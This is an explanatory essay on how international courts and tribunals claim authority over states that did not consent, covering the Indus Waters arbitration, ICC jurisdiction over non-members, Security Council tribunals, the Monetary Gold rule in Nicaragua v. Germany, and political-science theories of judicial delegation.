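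Still, the arbitrators checked their own appointments, and an outside review would be more convincing. Pakistan's lawyers told the Court of Arbitration that the World Bank can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion. India could not easily bring a case there itself, because its optional clause declaration excludes disputes with other Commonwealth countries, and reservations are reciprocal, so Pakistan could use the same exclusion against it. The ICJ relied on that exclusion in 2000 when it refused to hear Pakistan's claim over a naval aircraft that India had shot down.

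### The treaty in abeyance

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which rejected the accusation. The next day India announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan gave up support for cross-border terrorism. India's letter to Pakistan also cited population changes, the need for clean energy and Pakistan's alleged refusal to renegotiate. Pakistan answered that "abeyance" is not a term of international law and that the treaty remained in force.

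The arbitrators asked both governments whether this affected the court's jurisdiction, and only Pakistan replied. The Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (June 2025) held that the court had jurisdiction when the case was filed, on 19 August 2016, and that nothing one party did afterwards could remove it. The treaty has no provision allowing one country to suspend it, and it remains in force until both governments ratify another treaty to end it.

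The arbitrators also quoted a 1972 ICJ judgment in a case that India had brought against Pakistan. India had argued that the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization could not hear Pakistan's complaint under the aviation treaties between them because those treaties were no longer in operation. The ICJ answered that one purpose of a jurisdiction clause may be to test whether a suspension is valid, and that such clauses would be of little use if a government could defeat them merely by announcing a suspension.

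This reasoning let the arbitrators avoid deciding what "abeyance" meant or whether India had grounds for it. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025) records that they applied the same rule to the neutral expert, whose proceedings India had started. According to Dawn's *Pakistan hails Hague court's supplemental award in Indus Waters case* (2025), India responded that it had never recognised the tribunal's legal existence and that the tribunal's awards were "per se void".

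The tribunal continued, and in August 2025 it ruled that India must in general let the western rivers flow to Pakistan, with only narrow exceptions for power plants. Its award of 15 May 2026 dealt with pondage, the limited amount of water a plant may store to generate power when demand is high. The permitted amount depends partly on how much power the plant can generate and when it is expected to run, so a designer could justify a larger reservoir by exaggerating these figures. India must now use a "realistic, well-founded, and defensible projection" of both, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026). India's foreign ministry dismissed any decision by the tribunal as "null and void", Scroll's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reported.

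By then Pakistan had also asked the tribunal to rule on the treaty's status and to restrict work at Ratle. India did not respond to an invitation to the April 2026 hearing (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing*, 2026). On 31 August the arbitrators took up the question they had left open a year earlier. They held that "abeyance" could only mean that India had suspended or terminated the treaty on its own, which no provision allows (Ziegler, *Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) orders India to honor water-sharing agreement*, 2026).

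They also barred India from pouring concrete above certain levels on Ratle's dam wall and power intake until 90 days after the neutral expert's final decision. *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan* (Ahmed and Saaliq, 2026) reports that the decision is due in July 2027. In the meantime, India must report changes to the construction schedule. Its foreign ministry again called the tribunal "illegally constituted" and said that the treaty remains in abeyance, according to ThePrint.

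The awards have not brought India back into the treaty's procedures. Pakistan told the tribunal in June 2025 that the flow of the Chenab had twice changed sharply since the start of May. It said India had caused this by emptying and refilling the reservoir of another plant, Baglihar, and had not answered its request for an explanation. The arbitrators made no finding in that award on Pakistan's measurements or its interpretation of them. When floods threatened in August 2025, India sent warnings through its High Commission in Islamabad instead of through the treaty's commission. The neutral expert's work has continued, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *PCA Press Release* (2026) announced a revised timetable in January.

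### Refusing to appear

A state that stays away from a case remains a party to it, and the judgment binds it. The ICJ held this in Nicaragua's case against the United States, and the Indus arbitrators relied on that ruling. A state does not have to stay away to protect its position, because appearing only to dispute jurisdiction does not count as consent. Iran did this when Britain sued it over the nationalisation of its oil industry, and in 1952 the ICJ agreed that the court had no jurisdiction.

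By staying away, India gave up two of the seven seats on the tribunal, and the arbitrators had to piece together its objections from letters it had written to others. But its absence kept its position consistent, since it would be awkward to argue before a body that it says does not exist. The government can also tell voters that it never submitted to foreign judges.

China responded similarly to the South China Sea arbitration, which the Philippines began in January 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China returned the Philippine notice and did not appoint an arbitrator. In December 2014 it published a paper arguing that the case was really about sovereignty over islands, which the convention does not govern, and about sea boundaries, which China had excluded from arbitration in 2006. The tribunal treated the paper as an objection to jurisdiction, much as the Indus arbitrators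 later treated India's letters.

In 2015 the tribunal in the South China Sea arbitration decided that it could hear some of the Philippines' claims against China and postponed its decision on others. On 12 July 2016 it ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. It refused to rule on a standoff between Chinese and Philippine vessels at Second Thomas Shoal, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows states to exclude disputes about military activities and China had done so. China declared the award null and void and said it neither accepted nor recognised the ruling.

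China's original objection was more conventional than India's. China accepted that the convention was in force and allowed for tribunals of this kind, but denied that its consent covered these claims. But the convention leaves that question to the tribunal, in almost the same words as Article 36(6) of the ICJ Statute. When China called the award void, it invoked the same doctrine as Nicaragua and Guinea-Bissau, but there was no court to apply it. China has not accepted the ICJ's optional clause, so the Philippines could not use that clause to bring the question before the ICJ.

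The tribunal had also found that China unlawfully stopped Filipinos from fishing at Scarborough Shoal. China let them return in late 2016, after a new Philippine president improved relations with Beijing, but its coast guard later began blocking them again. For a time, China did part of what the award required while denying that the award had any legal force.

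## Authority over states and people who did not consent

India and China disputed how far their consent went, but each had ratified the treaty in question. Some courts claim power over people whose governments never joined.

Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. The third state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. Switzerland relied on this principle against France in 1932. France wanted to abolish old customs-free zones around Geneva, and cited an article of the Treaty of Versailles stating that the zones no longer suited present conditions. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that the article bound Switzerland, which was not a party to the treaty, only as far as Switzerland had accepted it.

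Under the rule, a treaty cannot impose new duties on states that did not join it, but it can still affect them. If two neighbours abolish tariffs between themselves, a third country's exporters may lose sales, and their government usually has no legal complaint.

### Nationals of non-members at the ICC

Under Article 12 of the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, the court can try a person if the alleged crime took place on a member's territory or if the accused is a member's national. A Russian accused of war crimes in Ukraine can therefore face trial in The Hague, although Russia has never joined. The United States, another non-member, has opposed this rule since the treaty was negotiated in 1998 and imposed sanctions on the court's judges and prosecutors.

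The usual defence of Article 12 is that members have delegated a power they already had:

1. A state may try anyone, including a foreigner, for a crime committed on its territory. It does not need the consent of the foreigner's government.
2. A state may pass this power on to another court.
3. ICC members have passed it on for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes.
4. The ICC may therefore try a foreigner for these crimes if they took place on a member's territory.

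The argument is consistent with the third-party rule because the foreigner's government acquires no duties. That government does not have to arrest the suspect, hand over evidence or help pay for the court. Nobody seriously disputes the first step for an ordinary crime, such as a murder by a tourist. Most disagreement is about the second step and whether the first covers soldiers and officials who act for their state.

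The territorial rule can cover a crime that begins in a non-member state. Myanmar is not a member of the ICC, but Bangladesh is, and in 2018 the judges held that the court could have jurisdiction over the deportation of Rohingya from Myanmar to Bangladesh. Part of the crime took place in Bangladesh, because deportation is complete only when the victims cross a border.

In *High Crimes and Misconceptions*, Madeline Morris (2001) objected that handing a case to an international court is different from trying it in a national court. An international verdict carries more weight, and the defendant's government has less room to negotiate a compromise than it would with another government. She was most concerned about official acts. If a pilot bombs a target on orders, trying the pilot in effect means judging the government's policy, which an international court normally cannot do without that state's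 consent.

Dapo Akande (2003), in *The Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court over Nationals of Non-Parties*, replied that states had been making similar arrangements for decades. Treaties on hijacking and hostage-taking let a member try a suspect found on its territory, even if the suspect's own country has not joined. A 1972 European convention lets one state ask another to prosecute on its behalf without the consent of the suspect's government. National courts have also tried foreign soldiers for war crimes committed under orders, so the official character of an act does not by itself prevent a trial.

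Akande has the stronger legal argument, because Morris's points about weight and diplomacy give states reasons to dislike the arrangement but do not show that international law forbids it. Morris's points did influence the court's later design. In 2010, members added rules on aggression, the crime for which judging an individual most clearly requires judging the state. They excluded aggression by nationals of non-members or on a non-member's territory from the court's jurisdiction, unless the Security Council refers the case.

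### Giving what one does not have

Michael Newton (2016), in *How the International Criminal Court Threatens Treaty Norms*, challenged the argument with the maxim that nobody can give what they do not have. Afghanistan joined the ICC in 2003, but it had agreed with the United States that only American authorities could try American troops there. Newton argued that if Afghanistan had no power to try an American soldier, it could not give the ICC that power.

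Two replies appeared the same year. Carsten Stahn distinguished a state's underlying authority over crimes on its territory from its freedom to arrest and try particular people. An agreement about visiting troops limits only that freedom. Roger O'Keefe argued in *"Quid," Not "Quantum"* that what matters is whether a state has territorial jurisdiction at all, however much of it a treaty leaves the state free to use. On this view, Afghanistan's grant of jurisdiction to the court stands even if it broke a promise to the United States.

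The Rome Statute supports the view that the International Criminal Court (ICC) keeps its jurisdiction even when a member has agreed with another state not to surrender certain people. Article 98 restricts the court from asking a member to surrender someone if that would breach such an agreement. The drafters would hardly have needed this provision if these agreements removed the court's jurisdiction. In March 2020, ICC judges authorised an investigation in Afghanistan that covered American personnel, and left the effect of the agreements to be decided later. The prosecutor set the American part aside in 2021, so the judges never had to decide the question.

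Immunity is a harder problem for the delegation argument. In 2002 the ICJ held that Belgium could not issue an arrest warrant for the Congo's serving foreign minister, even for war crimes. National courts must respect the same immunity for a foreign president or prime minister in office. Akande accepted that a treaty among members could not remove this immunity from a non-member's leaders.

In 2019, in a case about Jordan's failure to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, the ICC's appeal judges held that customary international law gives heads of state no immunity before an international court. But if no member could try a serving foreign president in its own courts, it is difficult to see how the members could have given the court that power. The judges answered that immunity exists to stop one state from judging another, whereas an international court acts for the international community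 as a whole. That may be right, but it bases the court's power on something other than its members' own jurisdiction, and a non-member such as Sudan has not consented to that either.

### Israel's challenge

Israel is not a member of the ICC. Palestine accepted the court's jurisdiction in January 2015 and became a member that April. In February 2021 the judges decided by two to one that the court's territorial jurisdiction covers Gaza and the West Bank, including East Jerusalem. The majority reasoned that Palestine had joined by the proper procedure and should be treated like any other member, and declined to decide whether it was a state under general international law. They also put off ruling on an argument based on the Oslo Accords, the agreements of the 1990s that gave the Palestinians limited self-government but no criminal jurisdiction over Israelis.

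Israel raised both points in September 2024 in *Israel’s challenge to the jurisdiction of the Court* (2024). The Rome Statute allows a state to challenge jurisdiction if that state's acceptance of jurisdiction is required. *The Appeals Chamber Decides Israel’s Appeals* (Opinio Juris, 2025) explains that Israel claimed to be such a state because it does not consider Palestine a state that can delegate territorial jurisdiction.

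The Oslo argument resembles Newton's argument about Afghanistan, but Afghanistan clearly had jurisdiction over its territory before it promised not to use that jurisdiction. Israel can say that the Palestinian authorities never had jurisdiction over Israelis and received only the powers in the accords. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the British government asked the court in 2024 to consider whether the court could try Israelis if Palestine itself could not. The best answer is that an occupying power does not become sovereign over the territory it occupies. The accords would then divide the exercise of a jurisdiction that belonged to the Palestinians all along, and Stahn's distinction would apply again. This answer works only if a Palestinian state exists to hold the jurisdiction, or if membership of the court is enough.

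The judges have not yet answered either point. On 21 November 2024 a pre-trial chamber, the panel that handles a case before trial, rejected the challenge as premature and issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant. In April 2025 the appeal judges found that the chamber had erred in law by not properly addressing Israel's right to bring the challenge, and sent the challenge back to the chamber for a decision.

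Israel then asked the chamber to withdraw the warrants because a challenge to the court's jurisdiction was open again. The chamber refused in July. In October it denied Israel permission to appeal, noting that the appeal judges had known of the warrants and had not cancelled them, according to the text reproduced in Human Rights Voices' *Israel & the International Criminal Court*.

In December 2025, Israel lost a separate appeal, by three votes to two, over whether the prosecutor had to notify it again after the attacks of 7 October 2023. JURIST's *ICC appeals chamber affirms jurisdiction to investigate alleged war crimes in Gaza* wrongly presents that ruling as a decision on jurisdiction. By early December 2026, the court had still not decided Israel's challenge based on statehood and the Oslo Accords, filed more than two years earlier. According to Opinio Juris' *When Will the OTP Seek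 to Confirm the Charges Against Netanyahu* (2026), prosecutors had shown no sign by August of asking judges to confirm the charges, the next step towards a trial.

The delay weakens the court's position. Denys Keshkentii and Nir Plesser argue that the court has never examined on the merits whether Palestine was a state when it accepted the court's jurisdiction. They add that the Palestinian government exercised no authority in Gaza in January 2015, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Keshkentii & Plesser on the Palestine Situation at the ICC* (2026). The second point is less persuasive, since a state does not normally lose legal jurisdiction over land it no longer controls. But a court that claims power over a non-member's leaders should be able to explain where that power comes from, and this one issued the warrants without first explaining it.

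Non-members cannot change the court's powers either. This is the third-party rule in reverse, since states outside a treaty cannot amend it for its members. The leaders of the United States, Russia and China issued a joint declaration about the ICC on 19 November 2026. According to Safa's *ورقة بحثية* (2026), a paper from a Palestinian research centre argued that the declaration changed neither the court's legal status nor the warrants.

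### Courts imposed by the Security Council

States that join the United Nations agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council relied on this agreement when it created the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and Rwanda in 1994, so neither tribunal needed a treaty with the countries concerned. The appeal judges in the *Tadić* case upheld the Council's power to create a tribunal this way.

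Rwanda's government had asked for a tribunal and held a seat on the UN Security Council at the time. It voted against the final plan, partly because the tribunal could not impose the death penalty. The resolution passed by thirteen votes to one, with China abstaining, and Rwanda still had to cooperate with the tribunal.

Consent is harder to establish for Yugoslavia. The state of Serbia and Montenegro claimed the old federation's UN seat, but the General Assembly rejected the claim in 1992, and the country joined as a new member only in November 2000. In 2004 the ICJ held that it had not been a member in 1999. If so, even the general consent that comes with UN membership is doubtful for the years when the tribunal was created and did much of its early work.

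The Rome Statute lets the UN Security Council refer a situation to the ICC even if the country concerned has not joined the court. The Council did this for Darfur, a region of Sudan, in 2005 and for Libya in 2011. Both resolutions ordered the government to cooperate with the court, which the Rome Statute alone could not require of a non-member. When Sudan joined the UN in 1956, more than forty years before the Rome Statute existed, it consented to the Council's power to keep the peace. The Council later decided that this power included ordering Sudan to cooperate with the ICC.

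Both resolutions also provided that if another non-member sent people to Sudan or Libya on an operation authorised by the Council, only that country could try them for what they did there. China, Russia and the United States have not joined the court, but they can help to send another non-member's nationals to it, exempt their own, and veto any referral they dislike. Russia and China vetoed a referral for Syria in 2014.

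A referral can create problems of fairness as well as consent. Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a militia leader in Darfur, argued that the Rome Statute did not apply in Sudan when he allegedly committed his crimes in 2003 and 2004, so he could not have known that he was breaking it. In 2021 the appeal judges agreed that they had to consider the law that applied to him at the time, but found that he could have foreseen being prosecuted for such acts. The court convicted him in October 2025.

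A recent Libyan case shows that judges can agree they have jurisdiction but disagree about who gave it to them. Osama Elmasry Njeem is accused of murder, torture and rape at a Tripoli prison starting in February 2015, four years after the Council's referral. On 2 November 2026 the ICC (2026) announced that three judges had unanimously upheld jurisdiction. Two of them held that the 2011 resolution still covers his alleged conduct. The third relied on a declaration in which Libya accepted the court's jurisdiction. Her reasoning is stronger because it does not require a referral made during one conflict to remain open indefinitely, but it depends on a government's willingness to consent.

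### The absent state at the International Court of Justice

The ICJ has been more protective of absent states. Its rule comes from the *Monetary Gold* case of 1954. German forces had taken gold from Rome in 1943, and an arbitrator found that it belonged to Albania. Britain wanted the gold because Albania had not paid damages the ICJ had awarded it for warships struck by mines. Italy wanted the gold because Albania had nationalised a bank in which Italy had a large interest. Italy sued Britain, France and the United States, which controlled the gold, and Albania stayed out of the case.

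To decide Italy's claim, the judges would first have had to decide whether Albania had wronged Italy. They refused, holding that Albania's legal interests "would form the very subject-matter of the decision" and that the Court could not rule on them without Albania's consent. All four states before the Court had accepted its jurisdiction, but their acceptance could not replace Albania's consent. Albania did not receive its share of the gold until 1996.

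The Court applies this rule narrowly, because it could hear very few cases if it refused every one in which a judgment might reflect badly on an absent state. In 1992 it allowed Nauru to sue Australia over phosphate mining on the island, although Britain and New Zealand had shared responsibility for governing it. The judges could assess Australia's conduct without first deciding whether the other two had broken the law. In 1995 they refused to hear Portugal's complaint that Australia had made a treaty with Indonesia over East Timor's seabed oil. They could not rule against Australia without first deciding that Indonesia had no right to make the treaty, and Indonesia had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

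### Nicaragua v. Germany

Nicaragua's case against Germany is the current test of the International Court of Justice's authority over states that did not consent. Nicaragua alleges that Germany, by supplying arms and other support to Israel, assisted genocide in Gaza, failed to prevent it, and failed to ensure respect for the laws of war. Germany supplied 31% of Israel's imports of major arms in 2021–25, second only to the United States, according to Law for Palestine's *Nicaragua v. Germany before the ICJ* (2026). In April 2024 the Court refused by fifteen votes to one to order emergency measures against Germany, but it did not dismiss the case.

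Germany's main objection under the *Monetary Gold* rule is that the Court cannot judge its conduct without first judging Israel's. JURIST reported that, at the hearings of 7–10 September 2026, Germany's representative said a ruling on the legality of a third country's actions would set a "dangerous" precedent. Germany also argued that some of the claims concern events before 2008, which its optional clause declaration excludes. The Court had not ruled on these objections by early December. *Germany asks UN top court to throw out Israel arms export case* (Van den Berg, 2026) reported that a decision was expected before the end of the year. Law for Palestine, an advocacy group that supports the case, expected one before February 2027.

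Just Security's *Nicaragua v. Germany* (2025) makes the most detailed argument for letting the case proceed. It relies on the difference between a state and its officials:

1. Germany had a duty to use its influence to prevent Israeli officials from committing genocide.
2. Germany did not use its influence.
3. Israeli officials committed genocide.
4. Germany therefore breached its duty.

None of these steps concerns Israel's responsibility as a state. That responsibility would follow from the third step only if one added the premise that a state answers for its officials. On this account, Israel's responsibility is a consequence of the reasoning rather than a condition for it, as with Britain and New Zealand in the Nauru case. The article cites the ICJ's 2007 ruling that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, where the killers' acts were not attributable to any state.

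The logic is sound, but the judges may find the distinction too fine. Everyone accepts that a state is responsible for what its officials do, so a finding that Israeli officials committed genocide would in effect be a finding against Israel. The Srebrenica case did not raise this difficulty, because no absent state was responsible for the killers. The Court also used broader language in the East Timor case, where it refused to give a judgment that would imply evaluating an absent state's conduct.

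Just Security concedes that if Nicaragua claims that Germany assisted Israel, as a state, in committing genocide, the Court must first establish that Israel did so. The Court would at least have to wait for the outcome of South Africa's genocide case against Israel, which van den Berg reports will not be heard in full until late 2029. The claim most likely to survive is that Germany exported weapons despite a known risk that Israeli forces would use them unlawfully. The judges could examine what German officials knew and did about that risk without deciding whether Israeli forces used the weapons unlawfully.

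### Binding an outsider and affecting it

Of these three kinds of authority, only the Security Council's creates duties for a state that has not accepted the court, and those duties come from the UN Charter. The ICC cannot order Israel or Russia to do anything, but it can make travel risky for their leaders, because ICC members have a duty to arrest them. After the December 2025 ruling on Israel, Just Security concluded that the court gives non-members' sovereign rights only limited protection.

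Under its *Monetary Gold* rule, the ICJ will not judge the conduct of an absent state. This goes beyond the third-party rule, since a judgment against Germany would not bind Israel anyway. The ICC can take a different approach because it rules on the guilt of individuals, while the ICJ rules on the responsibility of states. Akande used this distinction to argue that *Monetary Gold* is generally no obstacle to ICC trials, and an article in Just Security uses it to argue that Nicaragua's case could still proceed. The distinction is convincing for a soldier who kills prisoners against orders, but much less so for a prime minister charged over the conduct of a war.

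An absent state can also lose the protection of *Monetary Gold* without becoming a defendant. Britain did not consent to a case before the ICJ over Mauritius's claim to the Chagos Islands, so the UN General Assembly asked the Court for an advisory opinion. In 2019 the judges advised by thirteen to one that Britain must end its administration of the islands. Mauritius then brought a case over its sea boundary with the Maldives before a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The Maldives invoked *Monetary Gold*, because the boundary depended on who owned the islands and Britain was absent. In 2021 the chamber rejected the objection, holding that the advisory opinion had in effect settled the question of sovereignty. Neither decision bound Britain, but the advisory opinion allowed the boundary case to go ahead without Britain's consent.

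## Why states delegate to judges and how much control they keep

Most states that appear before an international court have at some point accepted its authority. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, define international delegation as two or more states authorising an international body to make decisions or act. Governments that promise to cut tariffs have made a commitment, and they delegate if they also let a panel decide whether each of them has kept the promise.

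This broad definition includes the power to give non-binding advisory opinions, as well as powers that no state held on its own, such as settling a dispute between two others. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, used a large data set drawn from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that almost half of international agreements delegate something, most often the settlement of disputes.

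### Why governments want a judge

States delegate to judges partly to make their promises credible. Suppose two governments agree to open their markets. Each knows that both will later face industries that want protection. A government that now intends to keep its promise may prefer to break it in five years, so the promise is more credible if an outsider can rule on whether it has been broken.

Judges also fill gaps in treaties. No treaty covers every case, and governments cannot renegotiate whenever a new case comes up. For example, the WTO agreements let a government raise tariffs temporarily if a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry. One agreement requires the surge to result from unforeseen developments, but a later agreement on the same subject does not mention this requirement, so judges had to decide whether it still applied.

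A third reason states delegate to courts is to monitor other states. It is often hard to find out what another government is doing, and harder to tell whether it amounts to a breach. Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, argue that a court makes both easier because it investigates complaints and publicly names the state that broke the rules. Other states are then more likely to retaliate against that state and less likely to trust it in future negotiations.

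Helfer and Slaughter argue that a ruling can encourage compliance even though a government willing to break its promise can also ignore the judge. The ruling gives other governments new information and gives people inside the country an argument for compliance. For example, a company that pays more for steel because of an illegal tariff can quote the ruling when it lobbies. Their reasoning is convincing for trade, where somebody at home usually gains from compliance, but less so for a border war that most voters support.

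Governments sometimes also delegate to judges so that someone else takes the blame. In 1984, the United States and Canada let the International Court of Justice (ICJ) draw their sea boundary in the Gulf of Maine. According to Alter's *Agents or Trustees?* (2008), this allowed both governments to distance themselves from a decision that was bound to anger fishermen.

In return for the benefits of delegation, states give up some freedom to decide for themselves and risk rulings they dislike. Bradley and Kelley point out that how much a state gives up or risks varies greatly between members of the same body. A country that rarely sends soldiers abroad risks little by joining the International Criminal Court (ICC), while the United States would risk much more.

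### Binding oneself and binding others

How much control a state gives up also depends on whose conduct the judges will review. Alter (2008), in *Delegating to International Courts*, illustrates this with a king who appoints judges to settle his subjects' quarrels and to check that his tax collectors follow his laws. The king gives up very little, because no judge can rule against him. Alter calls this other-binding delegation. It becomes self-binding when the ruler, or in a modern state the legislature, accepts that judges may find its own laws unlawful.

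States use international courts both to check other bodies and to bind themselves. If the European Commission fines a company for fixing prices, the company can ask the EU court in Luxembourg to annul the fine. Member states created the Commission to enforce their rules, and a judge who corrects it takes no lawmaking power from them. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, states bind themselves. In 1981 the Strasbourg court ruled that a law in Northern Ireland that made sex between men a crime violated the right to private life, and the United Kingdom changed the law the following year.

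Alter argues that most of the growth in international judging since 1990 has been other-binding. This would explain why governments accepted so many independent courts and why relatively few rulings cause major political controversy. The distinction is harder to apply when officials do what their government wants. Alter counts the review of administrators as other-binding as long as the court leaves legislation alone. But in 2001, when WTO judges rejected a US agency's justification for restricting lamb imports, they also rejected a measure the president had approved.

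### The tools of control

Political scientists often describe delegation with principal–agent theory, which economists developed to study relationships such as the one between an owner and a manager. The principal hires an agent but cannot watch everything the agent does, so it uses rewards and punishments to control the agent. Applied to courts, the theory predicts that judges will avoid offending the states that can punish them. The legal scholar Paul Stephan, whom Alter quotes, argued that judges have an incentive not to upset states that they know can replace them.

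States have five main tools, and four of them normally require other states to cooperate.

| Tool | What states can do | Why it is hard to use |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Choose judges who share their views | Other states have their own candidates. A candidate for the ICJ needs a majority in both the General Assembly and the Security Council |
| Reappointment | Deny a second term to a judge whose rulings they dislike | Other states may like the rulings. Judges at the ICC and the European Court of Human Rights serve only one full term |
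| Budget | Cut or withhold the court's money | Every state that uses the court suffers, and a larger organisation often pays for the court out of its general budget |
| Rewriting the law | Amend the treaty, or adopt an official interpretation that reverses a ruling | States that gained from the ruling will resist. A binding interpretation of the WTO agreements needs three-quarters of the members, and a change to the EU treaties needs all of them |
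| Exit | Leave the court or the treaty | A state can do this alone, but usually loses other benefits of membership |

States occasionally choose to give up a means of controlling judges. When Iran and the United States set up a tribunal in 1981 to settle claims between them, they provided money in advance, which made it harder for either government to pressure the judges later.

The theory is hard to test. Alter notes that scholars have used it to argue both that governments control the EU court, because its judges need reappointment after six years, and that the court is fairly free, because governments must agree unanimously to change the treaties. Counting punishments does not help either, because if states never punish a court, its judges may be independent or may be so afraid that no punishment is necessary.

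### Alter's case for trustees

Alter's alternative is that judges are trustees, people whom states choose for their own judgment and expect to be hard to control. Her argument in *Agents or Trustees?* has five steps:

1. States turn to judges when they want others to believe that a decision is not political. A judge who took orders would be useless for this purpose.
2. They therefore select people with a professional reputation, tell them to decide by their own best judgment, and ask them to serve a wider public that relies on the law.
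3. Such people care about their standing as judges, and may accept a punishment sooner than damage it.
4. A threat from one angry government is seldom credible, because it needs the support of other states. Some of them will like the ruling, and others will want the court for their own cases.
5. Threats to punish the court therefore have little effect. Governments have to persuade the judges, attack the ruling in public, or keep disputes out of court.

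As evidence, Alter chose Nicaragua's case at the ICJ and the WTO dispute over lamb. In both, judges ruled against the United States and could expect it to be furious. The WTO's Appellate Body had already ruled, in a case about Argentine restrictions on footwear, that a government must show that a surge of imports was unforeseen. The United States had argued in that case that politicians should resolve the contradiction between the two agreements. In 2001 the Appellate Body applied the same rule to US restrictions on lamb from Australia and New Zealand. American critics accused it of inventing obligations, but the US government lifted the restrictions nine months early. States did not replace judges, cut the court's budget or rewrite its powers in either case.

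Two cases can refute the claim that judges always give way to powerful states, but Alter acknowledges that they cannot show how often judges do so. The second and fourth steps of her argument are also open to challenge. The second depends on the assumption that states mainly want good judges, and the fourth on the assumption that punishing a court takes many states.

In *Agents, trustees, and international courts* (2012), Manfred Elsig and Mark Pollack challenged the second assumption. They used principal–agent theory to predict how governments would behave when filling seats on the Appellate Body, and surveyed fifteen years of appointments. They found that governments questioned candidates closely about specific legal issues. The 2014 version reports that states backed candidates whose views were close to their own and opposed those they considered activist or biased. Selection became more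 political over time as governments reacted to earlier rulings.

Alter had accepted that states have some control when they appoint judges, but had already argued that no single state can fill an international bench with its favourites. Elsig and Pollack show that governments care about more than a candidate's reputation, which weakens the second step of Alter's argument. Alter's point about single states can still hold, because a candidate who must be acceptable to the United States, the European Union and China is unlikely to be a loyal agent of any of them. Showing that screening works as control would also require evidence that it changes the rulings.

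### Do dependent tribunals work better?

Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, argue that states do better with judges they can control tightly. An arbitrator whom two governments choose for one dispute, and who hopes they will choose him again, has good reason to find a result both can accept. A permanent judge has less reason to do so, and may follow moral ideals or the interests of other states. If he does, they argue, governments will ignore the rulings and stop using the court.

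To test this, Posner and Yoo gave each tribunal one point for each of five features: compulsory jurisdiction, permanence, fixed terms for judges, a right for third parties to intervene, and the possibility that a state will face a bench with none of its own nationals. Ad hoc arbitration scored zero and the WTO's Appellate Body scored five. They compared these scores with how often states used each tribunal and how often the losing side complied.

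Posner and Yoo's best comparison is between the WTO and the trade agreement that preceded it, the GATT, because the two dealt with the same subject but differed sharply in independence. Governments filed about 9 complaints a year under the GATT and about 35 a year in the WTO's first nine years. But the WTO had more members and covered more kinds of trade. When they used only the GATT's last six years and adjusted for the number of pairs of members that could face each other in a dispute, the difference nearly vanished. Full compliance was higher under the WTO (73% against 54%), but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

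Posner and Yoo put full compliance at the ICJ at 40% when jurisdiction rested on optional clause declarations and 72% when it had another basis. The two European courts had high scores for independence and good records, but Posner and Yoo left them out of the final comparison, arguing that Europe is a political community and its courts resemble national ones.

Helfer and Slaughter answered in the same journal. They listed fifteen tribunals that Posner and Yoo had omitted, all independent by the five-point test, and asked why governments kept creating such courts if they did not work. They also noted that the three tribunals Posner and Yoo had explained away, the two European courts and the WTO's, had scored highest on both independence and effectiveness. They argued that it matters a great deal whether private parties can sue, which the five-point test leaves out. Their own theory is that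 states choose "constrained independence". States make judges formally independent so that their promises are credible, but limit the judges in less obvious ways, through the design of the court, political pressure and the norms of the legal profession.

The complaint about the three excluded courts is the most damaging. Without them, too few tribunals remain to show that independence does harm, and Posner and Yoo fall back on the weaker claim that nobody has shown that it helps. The ICJ figures do not support the stronger claim either. The same judges, with the same terms and salaries, heard both groups of cases, so the gap probably has more to do with how willing the losing government was to have the case heard than with the judges' independence. Helfer and Slaughter's point about new courts is less persuasive, because governments have also created courts that hardly anyone uses, so creating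 a court is weak evidence that it works.

### Does the EU court heed threats?

A more direct test is whether judges change their rulings when governments object. *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints* (2008), by Clifford Carrubba, Matthew Gabel and Charles Hankla, applied this test to EU court rulings from 1987 to 1997. Governments that are not parties to a case in that court can submit written observations on how the judges should decide it. The study weighted each government's observations by its votes in the Council, where ministers adopt EU laws, and found that the side with more votes behind it was more likely to win. It concluded that the judges were responding both to the threat that governments would refuse to comply and to the threat that they would override the ruling by changing the law.

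Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell reanalysed the same data in *The European Court of Justice, State Non-compliance, and the Politics of Override* (2012) and came to the opposite conclusion. They argued that the threat of override was not credible, and that the European Commission's observations predicted rulings better than governments' observations did. They also argued that when governments did act against a ruling, the court continued in the same direction.

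States can override a court's ruling, but doing so is difficult. In 1990 the European Court of Justice ruled that workplace pensions count as pay, so employers must provide them to men and women on equal terms. Governments feared enormous bills for past years, and in 1992 they added a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty that limited the ruling, in most cases, to pensions earned after the date of the judgment. All twelve member states had to agree to the protocol, and it still left employers bound to provide equal pensions for work after that date.

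Stone Sweet and Brunell (2013) set out three tests for a trustee court in *Trustee Courts and the Judicialization of International Regimes*: its interpretation of the law is authoritative, its jurisdiction is compulsory, and states find it virtually impossible to reverse its important rulings. They argue that the EU court, the European Court of Human Rights and the WTO's judges all met these tests. They also found that these courts practised "majoritarian activism", adopting rules that most states already followed or supported but that could not have won unanimous approval.

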